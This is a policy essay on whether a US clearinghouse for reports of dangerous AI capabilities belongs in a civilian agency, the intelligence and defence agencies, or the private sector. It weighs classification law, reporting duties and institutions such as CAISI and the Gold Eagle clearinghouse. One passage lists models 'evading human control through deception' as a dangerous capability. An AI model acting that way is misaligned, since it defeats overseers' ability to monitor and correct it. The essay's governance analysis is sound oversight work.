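# Should an AI Information-Sharing Centre Sit in Government or the Private Sector? National Security and Classified Information

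## What an AI reporting function does and what secrecy rules demand of it

An AI information-sharing centre is an office that receives reports of dangerous abilities in AI systems, works out how serious they are, and warns the agencies and companies that can act on them. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, the maker fixes it, and the public learns of it afterwards. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted that practice to AI after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. Their proposal is detailed enough to show what the office would do day to day.

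People who agree that such an office should exist disagree about where to put it. Some of the knowledge that helps to interpret a report is classified, meaning that the government restricts it by law because disclosing it would harm national security. Some of the bodies that would have to respond are intelligence and defence agencies. But most of the reports would come from private companies, whose test results are not usually government secrets. The weight given to secrecy in choosing a location should therefore depend on which information is secret. American law matters most here because most of the leading developers are American.

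### From finder to defender

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI system that can serve defence or research but could also cause serious harm. For example, a model that finds unknown flaws in software helps both the people who patch the software and those who want to break into it. O'Brien and colleagues took their working list of these capabilities from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The list has three entries: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful offensive cyber operations; and evading human control through deception. They would add manipulation and political persuasion, and the ability to plan and act autonomously. Many of their interviewees thought the existing definitions too vague. This makes it hard for the office receiving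 reports to get the right information, since companies that fear liability for silence will report everything, while those that doubt their legal protection will hold things back.

Unlike an incident report, a capability report can be made before any harm has occurred. It is valuable because it gives a head start, which lasts only while malicious actors either do not know that the capability exists or cannot access a system that has it. The office must therefore be able to keep information confidential even when no law classifies it.

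The reporting chain has three roles. The finder is whoever discovers the capability, who may be the developer's own testing team, an outside evaluator such as METR (which has tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic), an academic, a government tester or a whistleblower. The clearinghouse, which O'Brien and colleagues call the coordinator, takes in reports, sorts them by subject and urgency, and passes the noteworthy ones to defenders. Defenders are the bodies able to act on those reports, including government agencies, AI companies, computing providers and firms that make DNA to order.

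The proposed clearinghouse would be small, with 15 staff, a budget of about $8 million a year and between 100 and 1,000 reports annually, most of them from five to ten companies. A lead agency, not the clearinghouse, would convene a working group to respond to each type of danger: the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for cyberattacks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological weapons. The clearinghouse would remain responsible for dangers that no existing agency covers, such as a model that acts autonomously. Threats of mass fatalities would go to the President and the National Security Council.

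Each report would identify the developer and the model, list the capability tests and their results, describe the safeguards, state the computing power used in training, and carry a sensitivity marking. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because a competitor or a spy would want them and the clearinghouse doesn't need them for its sorting.

The US government has since ordered something narrower. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of 2 June 2026, directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and prioritise the release of patches. Companies' participation is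 voluntary. Because the clearinghouse covers only software flaws, a report that a model could help design a pathogen would have to go elsewhere.

### A biological-design tool, followed through the chain

O'Brien and colleagues trace one hypothetical report from start to finish. In it, an AI developer produces a new version of a biological-design tool, and academic biosecurity researchers who test it before release find that it could help someone make a weapon.

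If the law requires the company to report, the researchers tell the company and the company tells the clearinghouse. If no law requires this and the company stays silent, the researchers can go directly to the clearinghouse through a whistleblowing channel. Staff there send the report to the lead of the working group on AI and biological threats. The scenario gives the lead as "DoD/HHS", the defence and health departments together. An appendix to the same proposal tentatively names the health department alone and lists a defence agency among the participants, so the choice of lead was apparently unsettled.

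The lead then checks the finding in a Defense Department laboratory and brings in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which have their own laboratories. The lead also brings in the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, the State Department's nonproliferation staff, and the National Institutes of Health policy office that deals with risky research. Together they assess the impact and plan defences.

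Later steps again involve people outside government. Agencies may ask the developer to restrict access to the tool, and they may work with researchers and DNA synthesis companies to improve the screening of orders. A federal biomedical agency can explore whether the tool speeds up work on vaccines. Time for these steps is limited, because in the scenario a much broader set of actors could produce a similar tool within 6 to 12 months.

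The people along this route have very different rights to see classified information. The route starts with university researchers and company staff, goes on to defence scientists, and ends with commercial laboratories.

### Four flows of information

Four kinds of information move along the chain, and the secrecy rules treat them differently.

| Flow | In the biological example | Likely status |
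| --- | --- | --- |
| Company findings coming in | Results of the tests on the tool | Normally unclassified, though commercially sensitive and risky to publish |
| Government intelligence used to interpret them | What agencies know about groups that want such weapons | Classified |
| The combined analysis | The laboratory check, read together with the intelligence | Often classified |
| Warnings going out | Requests to the developer, alerts to DNA synthesis companies | Unclassified if they are to reach most recipients |

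The reasons lie mainly in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the general rulebook for American classified information. Under it, an official may classify a piece of information only if four conditions all hold:

1. The official has original classification authority, a written power to classify that comes from the President or by delegation.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had it produced, or controls it.
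3. The information falls into one of eight categories. They include intelligence sources and methods, scientific matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction.
4. Disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the official can identify or describe the damage.

A company's own test result will often meet the subject and damage conditions for classification, but it normally fails the one about government ownership or control. If a developer's staff test its model on its own computers, the government neither owns nor produced the result, and the result's legal position is the same however alarming it is.

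Sending the result to an agency complicates matters a little, because the agency then holds a copy and might claim to control it. The White House's 2009 order does not define control. The White House's earlier Executive Order 12958, since revoked, defined it as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. By that definition, an agency that merely receives a company's report does not control its contents. This reading is reasonable but far from settled. Even if the agency classified its own copy, it would not obviously gain any power over the original in the company's files, because the policy as a whole protects "government-held information", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

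The word "normally" allows for some exceptions. Work that a company does for an agency under contract can count as the government's own. A contractor or grantee who believes that such work needs classifying must protect it accordingly and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Findings from foreign governments are another exception. If Britain's AI Security Institute passed on a test result in confidence, it would count as foreign government information under the 2009 order, and its unauthorised disclosure would be presumed to damage national security.

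### How combination makes a secret

The reporting chain includes intelligence because a test score alone seldom shows how much danger there is. Officials will also want to know whether anyone hostile is looking for this kind of help, and O'Brien and colleagues note that US agencies have information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that companies cannot see. If an analyst at the clearinghouse explains a company's finding by paraphrasing a classified report, the new document takes on the report's markings. This is called derivative classification, and the analyst needs no classification authority to do it.

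Under the 2009 order, officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone, and if that connection itself meets the standards for classification. If three developers each reported a middling result on the same test, a table showing that all three are improving quickly, and that one of them guards its model poorly, might well qualify, even though each company could lawfully publish its own row. Because a clearinghouse exists to compile such tables, it would probably produce classifiable material before its staff had read any intelligence.

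Government testing has a similar effect. A June 2026 White House order directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers receive the assessments "as appropriate". A developer can therefore have an unclassified score from its own hacking test while the government holds another score for the same model that the developer may have no right to see.

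### The nuclear exception

The condition about government ownership does not apply to nuclear weapons. Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946. FAS's *Security Classification of Information* recounts that the Act moved atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission and kept the strict wartime controls on information, under the name Restricted Data. The current definition covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The encyclopaedia article *Restricted Data* explains that such data is called "born classified" because the definition applies no matter who created it. The 2009 order leaves the whole category to the Act.

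The phrase makes the rule sound more automatic than it is. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the Energy Department's rules for applying the Act. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the department's director of classification makes an initial determination. But if private persons in the United States generated the information without a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must determine in writing whether it is classified, and may not delegate the task. The wording does not make entirely clear how the presumption and the written decision fit together for a private laboratory. A developer whose model produced a plausible detail of weapon design would be wise to treat it as secret immediately.

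Individuals face this risk as well as companies. O'Brien and colleagues warn that someone who prompts a model into revealing nuclear secrets could face criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act, although the use of AI may raise new legal questions. That person needs to know how to report the finding safely before writing anything down. However, the exception covers only nuclear matters. Results about pathogens, chemical agents or software exploits follow the ordinary rule, and they make up a large part of what a clearinghouse would expect to receive.

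### Who may see what

American classified information has three levels. It is Confidential if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

Under the 2009 order, a person needs three things to see classified information: a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. A clearance is an agency's finding that the person is eligible for access up to a stated level. Need-to-know is a determination within the executive branch that the person requires the particular information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". A cleared engineer at an AI company therefore has no general right to browse the clearinghouse's classified files, even if they would be useful to the company.

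Organisations, as well as their employees, need government approval to have access to classified information. This approval is called a facility clearance, and a private body normally needs a government sponsor to get one. Staff must also read, discuss and store the most sensitive intelligence in secure rooms that the government has approved, with controls on entry and electronic devices.

Tear lines and the category of controlled unclassified information make it easier to share information. A tear line is the point in a classified report below which the author has rewritten the text for readers with a lower clearance or none, usually by leaving out how the government got the information. The 2009 order similarly requires writers, whenever practicable, to put a small classified part in a separate addendum or to prepare a version at the lowest possible level. Controlled unclassified information,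 the subject of the White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), is unclassified material that agencies must protect under law or policy. O'Brien and colleagues would have the clearinghouse use such protections when it passes on company reports, and would exempt trade secrets from release under the Freedom of Information Act.

Secrecy rules restrict sharing most at the final step, when information goes to the people who need it. A DNA synthesis company with no cleared staff can ordinarily receive only an unclassified warning, which must be written without revealing the intelligence behind it. Sharing with cleared recipients, including private operators of critical infrastructure, is easier because an agency may pass them another agency's classified information without asking first, unless the originating agency has marked the document as needing its consent.

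An agency head may also disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for it in an emergency, either to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must share as little as possible with as few people as possible and promptly report the disclosure to the originator, and the information stays classified. This provision might be enough for the worst week of a crisis, but it is a poor basis for an office that handles several hundred reports a year.

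### Three locations and four questions

The clearinghouse could have one of three main homes. The first is a civilian government office, for instance in the Department of Commerce, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025). O'Brien and colleagues prefer a government location, partly because of the security the information requires. The second is a centre built on the intelligence and defence agencies. The third is an organisation run by industry or a non-profit, similar to an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a membership body, usually private, through which organisations exchange information about threats.

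The supporters of these locations part on four questions of fact:

- Can a private body hold classified information?
- Does judging a capability report take secret knowledge, or mostly knowledge of AI?
- Will companies report candidly to a government?
- Which location would best protect the information and keep the service running?

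## The case for a civilian government office

O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to put the clearinghouse inside the US government, and all four possible hosts they consider are civilian. They discuss at length what the office must be good at, but write only one sentence about its security. Their recommendations also repeatedly rely on the argument that a legal duty to report requires a public body to receive the reports, though this argument has no section of its own.

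### What the office must be good at

They want the office to have four qualities. Technical expertise means having staff who understand evaluations (tests of a model's capabilities), know what current systems can do, and clearly understand how advanced AI might cause harm. Connectedness means having trusted relationships with government agencies, defenders outside government and the AI companies. Impartiality means that no single party controls the office or has too much influence over it, and that its funding and staffing protect its independence. Security means handling information well enough that all sides trust the office with it.

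A government office starts with good connections to other agencies but limited expertise in AI. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter version of the proposal, published by the Federation of American Scientists, concede that companies and civil society have much of the knowledge about AI models and that the government will need time to build its own. They still want government at the centre because it is responsible for national security and public safety, and because its agencies have expertise and legal powers on subjects such as biological weapons that are hard to find elsewhere. This is a good reason for agencies to act on capability reports, but a weaker reason for an agency to read them first.

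The case for a single office, wherever it sits, is simpler. A researcher who discovers a dangerous capability knows whom to tell. The office can issue a standard form and improve it over time, and a company needs to maintain only one relationship instead of a dozen. O'Brien and colleagues would still let a company directly call someone it knows at the health department.

They name four federal offices that already do something similar "to varying degrees". The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, is the closest match. The law requires banks to send it reports of suspicious transactions, and it makes those reports available to investigators. The National Response Center, which the Coast Guard staffs, takes calls about oil and chemical spills and alerts the responsible federal officials. The Defense Technical Information Center collects and distributes the Pentagon's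 research. The National Counterterrorism Center, which reports to the Director of National Intelligence, pools what agencies know about terrorism.

These precedents show that the government can run a clearinghouse, but they are mixed evidence for a civilian one. The counterterrorism centre is an intelligence body and the technical centre belongs to the Defense Department, so someone arguing for putting the centre in a defence or intelligence agency could cite them too.

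### The security argument and its missing steps

O'Brien and colleagues discuss security in only one sentence, in an appendix. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators had suggested that Congress look into an AI-focused ISAC to connect AI companies with the federal government. O'Brien and colleagues reply that they generally prefer a government location, partly because the information has national security implications and needs a high level of protection. They say more about scope, warning that an ISAC for all "AI risks" might receive so many reports that it would be slow to notice the few that matter. But Congress could also give a private body a narrow remit, so the worry about scope is not a reason to prefer government.

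The security argument needs several more steps before it supports a government location:

1. A test result alone doesn't show who is trying to obtain that kind of help, and much of what the government knows about this is classified.
2. Someone must combine the test result with the intelligence early enough to decide how urgent the report is.
3. Whoever does this needs clearances and approved rooms. A federal office can arrange them through its own department, whereas a private body normally needs a government sponsor.
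4. Over time the office will build up a catalogue of which models could help to make weapons and how well each developer guards them. Foreign intelligence services would want that catalogue, so its keeper needs protection against them.

The second step is the weakest, because the combining may not have to happen at the clearinghouse. O'Brien and colleagues describe a second scenario in which a company discovers partway through a training run that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the clearinghouse, which simply passes the report to CISA. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find and patch flaws. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later,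 its attacks have little effect.

The clearinghouse's staff don't need classified information in that example. They only need to recognise a cyber result and know that CISA handles such results. CISA or the National Security Council brings in any intelligence afterwards.

Other parts of the design require more of the clearinghouse. Its staff would decide which reports seem grave enough to go straight to senior officials, and they would handle dangers that no existing agency covers. They would also be the only people who see results from every company, a compilation that the government might well classify. The case for using cleared federal staff is fairly strong for these tasks but weak for routine sorting, and most reports would probably be routine.

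### Four candidate homes

O'Brien and colleagues found no obvious agency to host the office, and compared four existing ones. The table gives their arguments for each and the main difficulties, some of which arose after they wrote.

| Candidate | In its favour | Against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce | Took in developers' reports under Executive Order 14110; knows AI and hardware from running export controls; shares a department with the AI institute | Had neither the task nor the resources to coordinate; shared little with other agencies; lost its reporting role in 2025 |
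| US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), Commerce | AI expertise; belongs to a standards body that does not regulate; ties to industry and civil society through a consortium | Small budget; no statute sets out its duties |
| CISA, Homeland Security | Runs a system for sharing cyber threats with most of the relevant agencies; works with private defenders; its department also covers terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and disasters; can hold advisory meetings in private | Its own experience is mainly in cyber and infrastructure |
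| Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, Energy | Can draw on classified testing facilities in the national laboratories; close to the nuclear security agency; partnerships with industry and academia | Much smaller than the alternatives |

All four belong to federal departments, so each can hold classified information once its staff are cleared and its premises approved. The Department of Energy has the most experience, because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and administers the rules on Restricted Data.

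Kraprayoon and colleagues chose BIS because it was already receiving reports, understood the hardware, and knew the companies that rent out computing power. The first reason no longer holds. In 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after a struggle for influence among the President's advisers. This gave companies a reason to be wary of reporting dangerous capabilities to BIS, which runs export controls.

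The AI institute is in a better position in this respect, because its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), writes standards and does not enforce them. However, the institute and BIS are both in the Department of Commerce, which exists to promote economic growth, and that aim may conflict with delivering bad news about a leading industry. Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have talked about moving the institute to the departments of Energy, War (formerly Defense) or State. A bill before the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, calls for a study of moving it out of NIST but keeping it within Commerce.

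### Fifteen people and eight million dollars

Of the proposed budget of $8 million a year, $6 million would cover salaries and other employment costs for 15 staff, at $400,000 each. The rest would be $1.5 million for technology, including the reporting system; $300,000 for outreach, such as meetings of the lead agencies; and $200,000 for training. O'Brien and colleagues based these figures on the amount the President's 2025 budget set aside for CISA's work on software vulnerabilities, which they adapted to an office of 15.

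The estimate of 100 to 1,000 reports a year is based on who would send them. It assumes that five to ten companies will each run evaluations roughly every quarter, covering several capabilities. If "several" means five, that comes to between 100 and 200 results a year. Whistleblowers would add a few more. The rest of the range allows for independent researchers and members of the public, who could send many reports, most of them less reliable. The office could cope by giving known evaluators an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue. Even at 1,000 reports, each member of staff would handle only about 67 a year.

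The $8 million budget looks affordable, but the comparison with CISA may understate what the office would cost. The budget has no separate line for secure rooms, classified networks or security clearances. If the office needs regular access to intelligence, which is the main security reason for putting it in government, $8 million is probably too low. The budget also excludes government testing of models, which the proposal would have Congress fund separately through the AI institute.

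The office's workload could grow as well. Several experts whom Kraprayoon and colleagues consulted thought the government would eventually need continuous monitoring, because a series of small improvements can add up to a serious danger without any one of them triggering a warning. Kraprayoon and colleagues compare the initial office to a fire alarm, and Congress could expand the office once there is firmer evidence that models threaten national security. When they wrote in June 2024, they were not immediately concerned that existing models could meaningfully help malicious actors.

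### A duty to report needs a recipient

A company can send a voluntary report to anyone it trusts, but a compulsory scheme needs a named recipient, a deadline and a penalty for not reporting. O'Brien and colleagues want all three, and a way to check that reports are complete. They cite the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which sets a 72-hour limit for reporting a serious cyber incident to CISA. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers and for companies that report, which an industry body could not grant by itself.

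A private office can receive compulsory reports, provided that a public authority backs the requirement to report. American power companies, for example, must report certain cyber incidents to both the federal government and the Electricity ISAC, an industry body, under a reliability standard called CIP-008-6. A federal regulator approved the standard and oversees its enforcement. Putting the recipient in government is still simpler, and the three main attempts at compulsory reporting on advanced AI have all done so.

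Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the federal government on their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests. The main trigger was training that used more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. BIS collected the reports and, as part of a federal department, could hold classified material. But O'Brien and colleagues thought it was poorly placed to share the reports widely within government. They also doubted the legal basis for the reporting requirement, a section of the Defense Production Act that officials had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry.

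The scheme ended before a court could settle the matter. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Kraprayoon and colleagues had warned seven months earlier that the next administration might do this, so they wanted Congress to write the duty into law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. They must also send the office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are closer than the incident reports to what a clearinghouse would want, because developers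 must send them even if nothing has gone wrong.

The emergency office can easily receive company findings, because they are normally unclassified and SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. Some state officials have federal clearances, usually up to Secret, so the office is not wholly cut off from intelligence. But California cannot classify information for the United States or decide which federal secrets its staff may see. If a report needed comparing with intelligence, the office would have to send it to the federal government, which the law allows.

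**The EU AI Office.** The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Companies may also sign a 2025 code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send the office a report on each such model before releasing it, including their evaluation results. This makes the AI Office the nearest thing to a clearinghouse with legal backing, although its main purpose is to supervise companies.

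The Commission has its own rules for EU classified information, with cleared staff and four classification levels, so the AI Office can in principle handle secrets. But the office has no intelligence service to supply them. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, and the office would depend on what they or the United States chose to share.

Of the three recipients, only BIS had a direct route to American intelligence, and it no longer receives the reports. A bill in Congress would create a new duty but give the reports to an intelligence agency. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026. Commerce would write the rules, and developers would have to give the NSA access to their models before release. Gottheimer argues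 that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. The bill is consistent with the reasoning about legal duty even though it chooses an intelligence agency, so that reasoning favours a public recipient but does not settle whether it should be civilian.

### What civilian offices already do

Even without a federal duty to report, CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI) does much related work by agreement. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. A clearinghouse would need to occupy a similar position.

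NIST announced the centre's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the centre had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers had supplied versions with weaker safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that testing under the new agreements would take place in classified environments. A civilian office in a standards agency had therefore arranged to handle company models and classified information together.

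It also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which dates from November 2024 and includes the security agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies took part. Their tasks are to develop evaluation methods, assess national security risks together, and run exercises in which testers try to get a model to behave dangerously.

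The taskforce's membership overlaps heavily with the working groups that O'Brien and colleagues proposed five months earlier. The taskforce is the best American evidence that an office can obtain intelligence expertise without being an intelligence agency. But the evidence is limited, because the announcement describes who takes part and what they plan to do, and gives no example of the taskforce handling an urgent finding.

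Britain has taken the same approach further. Its AI Security Institute belongs to the science and technology department and has no regulatory powers, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. According to Transformer, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and those Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. This is a crude measure, because CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that nobody made public, but it suggests that a civilian body can stay close to the intelligence services and still be useful to the companies whose models it tests.

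### The objection about staff and computing power

An obvious objection is that the American centre is too small for the job. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports funding of $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer counts about $15 million, because the centre can also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The British institute has almost six times as much money as Transformer's figure, and more than three times the American centre's staff.

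An $8 million clearinghouse would therefore use four-fifths of CAISI's regular funding, but only about 2 per cent of the $414.2 million that the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes for BIS. The sum is small by federal standards, so CAISI's tight budget reflects what Congress has chosen to fund more than what a civilian office can do.

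Congress may soon choose differently. When the House science panel approved Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to give CAISI a basis in law in the summer of 2026, the bill would have authorised $20 million a year, though he told a hearing that the need was closer to $100 million. By late November, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), House Republicans hoped to pass legislation with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 before the new Congress meets on 3 January. A clearinghouse would take 40 per cent of a $20 million budget but 8 per cent of a $100 million one. Even if a bill passes, it would only authorise the spending, and appropriators would still have to provide the money.

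Money will not immediately solve the hiring problem. Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology director, told the same hearing that the experts the centre needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He hopes to attract them for limited "tours of duty". O'Brien and colleagues budgeted generously for each employee and would use special authority to hire directly, but they admit that a non-governmental office might recruit more easily, partly because it might not have to wait for security clearances.

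A clearinghouse needs very little computing power to read and forward a few hundred reports. Testing models independently takes much more, especially in a classified environment, where the model has to run on machines approved for secrets. CAISI's budget would not buy much computing of that kind, but CAISI doesn't have to own everything it uses. The Energy Department's laboratories belong to TRAINS, and the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Limited computing power is therefore a serious objection if the government wants to check every report itself, but much less so if it wants a reliable place to send them.

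Impartiality is harder to secure. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer links partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, left within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, although NIST has since announced guidance from the renamed centre on preparing for incidents during training and testing. In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that officials had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. The article relied on two anonymous former officials and also quoted the opposite view, that a closer connection to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money.

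A developer deciding whether to report a dangerous capability would have reason to notice all this, as would a rival developer wondering who might read its test results. Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to abolish by making its duties permanent, but that alone would not stop a president from dismissing its director or keeping its findings private. To get the impartial office that O'Brien and colleagues describe, Congress would probably also have to protect the director's tenure and require regular reports to its own committees.

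## The case for a centre built on the intelligence and defence agencies

The intelligence and defence agencies already have much of what a centre needs to judge the most serious reports: knowledge of hostile groups and states, cleared analysts, secure rooms, and computers approved for running a model in secret. A civilian office would have to borrow these, so supporters of an agency host would rather put the clearinghouse inside the agencies than connect a civilian office to them.

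Proposals differ over the part companies should play. In an agency-run centre, officials make the judgements, while companies supply models and information. The Trump administration has been building something like this since June 2026, in several parts with different leaders. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) instead proposes a shared centre, which companies would help govern and where they would receive classified intelligence as well as share what they know. Hersman is a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction.

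### The NSA and covered frontier models

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026, gives an intelligence agency, the NSA, the central role in judging which models are dangerous. The NSA's director sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" in a classified benchmarking process, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and other defence officials. The wording doesn't quite make clear whether the director also applies the threshold to each model.

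Developers take part voluntarily. A company can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together, and their early access is meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Because the partners receive the model before the public does, the government's 30 days may fall well before general release.

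Under this arrangement the agencies get the model itself, whereas the clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues propose would get a report about it. Having the model is an advantage because officials don't have to trust the developer's choice of tests or its honesty about the results. A classified benchmark can also include attack methods and targets that no private tester may lawfully see, and an analyst who knows what a foreign hacking unit can already do is well placed to judge how much a model would add to that unit's abilities.

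In other respects the scheme is narrower than a clearinghouse. Like the order's clearinghouse, it covers only cyber dangers. It also depends on the developer coming forward, and gives academics and whistleblowers no way to report something the developer has missed or hidden. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), major developers might decline to take part, or the criteria might be too narrow or the review too short to reveal the risks.

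According to the same analysis, federal systems full of sensitive model details could attract attackers, and participating companies may face probing questions about architecture and training data. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately leave both out of their reporting form. An agency that tests models needs more information than an office that sorts reports, so a leak from it would do more damage. The order provides for conditions on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, but by its own terms it creates no right enforceable against the government. A company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on whatever agreement it had signed.

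### A framework that stayed secret

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Two days later an official said that it was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would matter a great deal to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

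The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarises details that three people connected with the order leaked to Axios. According to them, agencies review closed models in secure environments, open-source models are exempt, and both the testing process and the framework itself are classified. This account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, so the details may be wrong. If the exemption is real, it leaves a large gap, because once a developer has posted a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it and the head start from early reporting is lost.

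In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release. She objects to a review without published rules, and compares it with export controls. For decades the government has published the thresholds for those controls, such as encryption key length or computing hardware performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish a rough test of computing power or capability so that developers know whether to expect a review.

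A developer could adjust a model to score just below a public threshold. But a company that cannot read the criteria has to ask whether its model is covered. The Ethical Tech Project (2026), a non-profit that De Mooy advises, adds that the review should have a time limit, after which the model can be released by default, and that developers should be able to contest a decision.

Order 14409 calls only for the benchmarking process to be classified. Keeping the whole framework from the public was a further choice, which an administration could also make with a civilian host, though it probably comes more easily to a group in which the NSA has a leading role. The secrecy makes it harder for this scheme to grow into a clearinghouse, because outside researchers cannot follow reporting rules that only officials and a few companies have read.

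### Gold Eagle

In July the White House announced the order's cybersecurity clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle. Hadas Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* describes it as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. AI companies, cybersecurity firms, banks and utilities use the platform to coordinate their scanning so that they don't all work on the same flaws. Suspected flaws are checked to see whether they are real, and a team of government and industry engineers then decides which to fix first.

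The White House described the participants as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies, but would not name them. Open-source software matters here because it is widely used, and the volunteers who often maintain it may lack the time or money to secure it.

*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported a month later that experts thought the government's promises overblown, although they said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That was an early judgement, and a better measure would be how often users install a patch for a confirmed flaw before attackers exploit it. Money may also limit what Gold Eagle can do. The order relies on existing funds, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027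 budget request.

Even if Gold Eagle succeeds, it would be weak evidence for having an intelligence agency host the centre. The order gave the Treasury the lead, and a patch has to reach everyone who runs the software, which leaves little room for secrecy.

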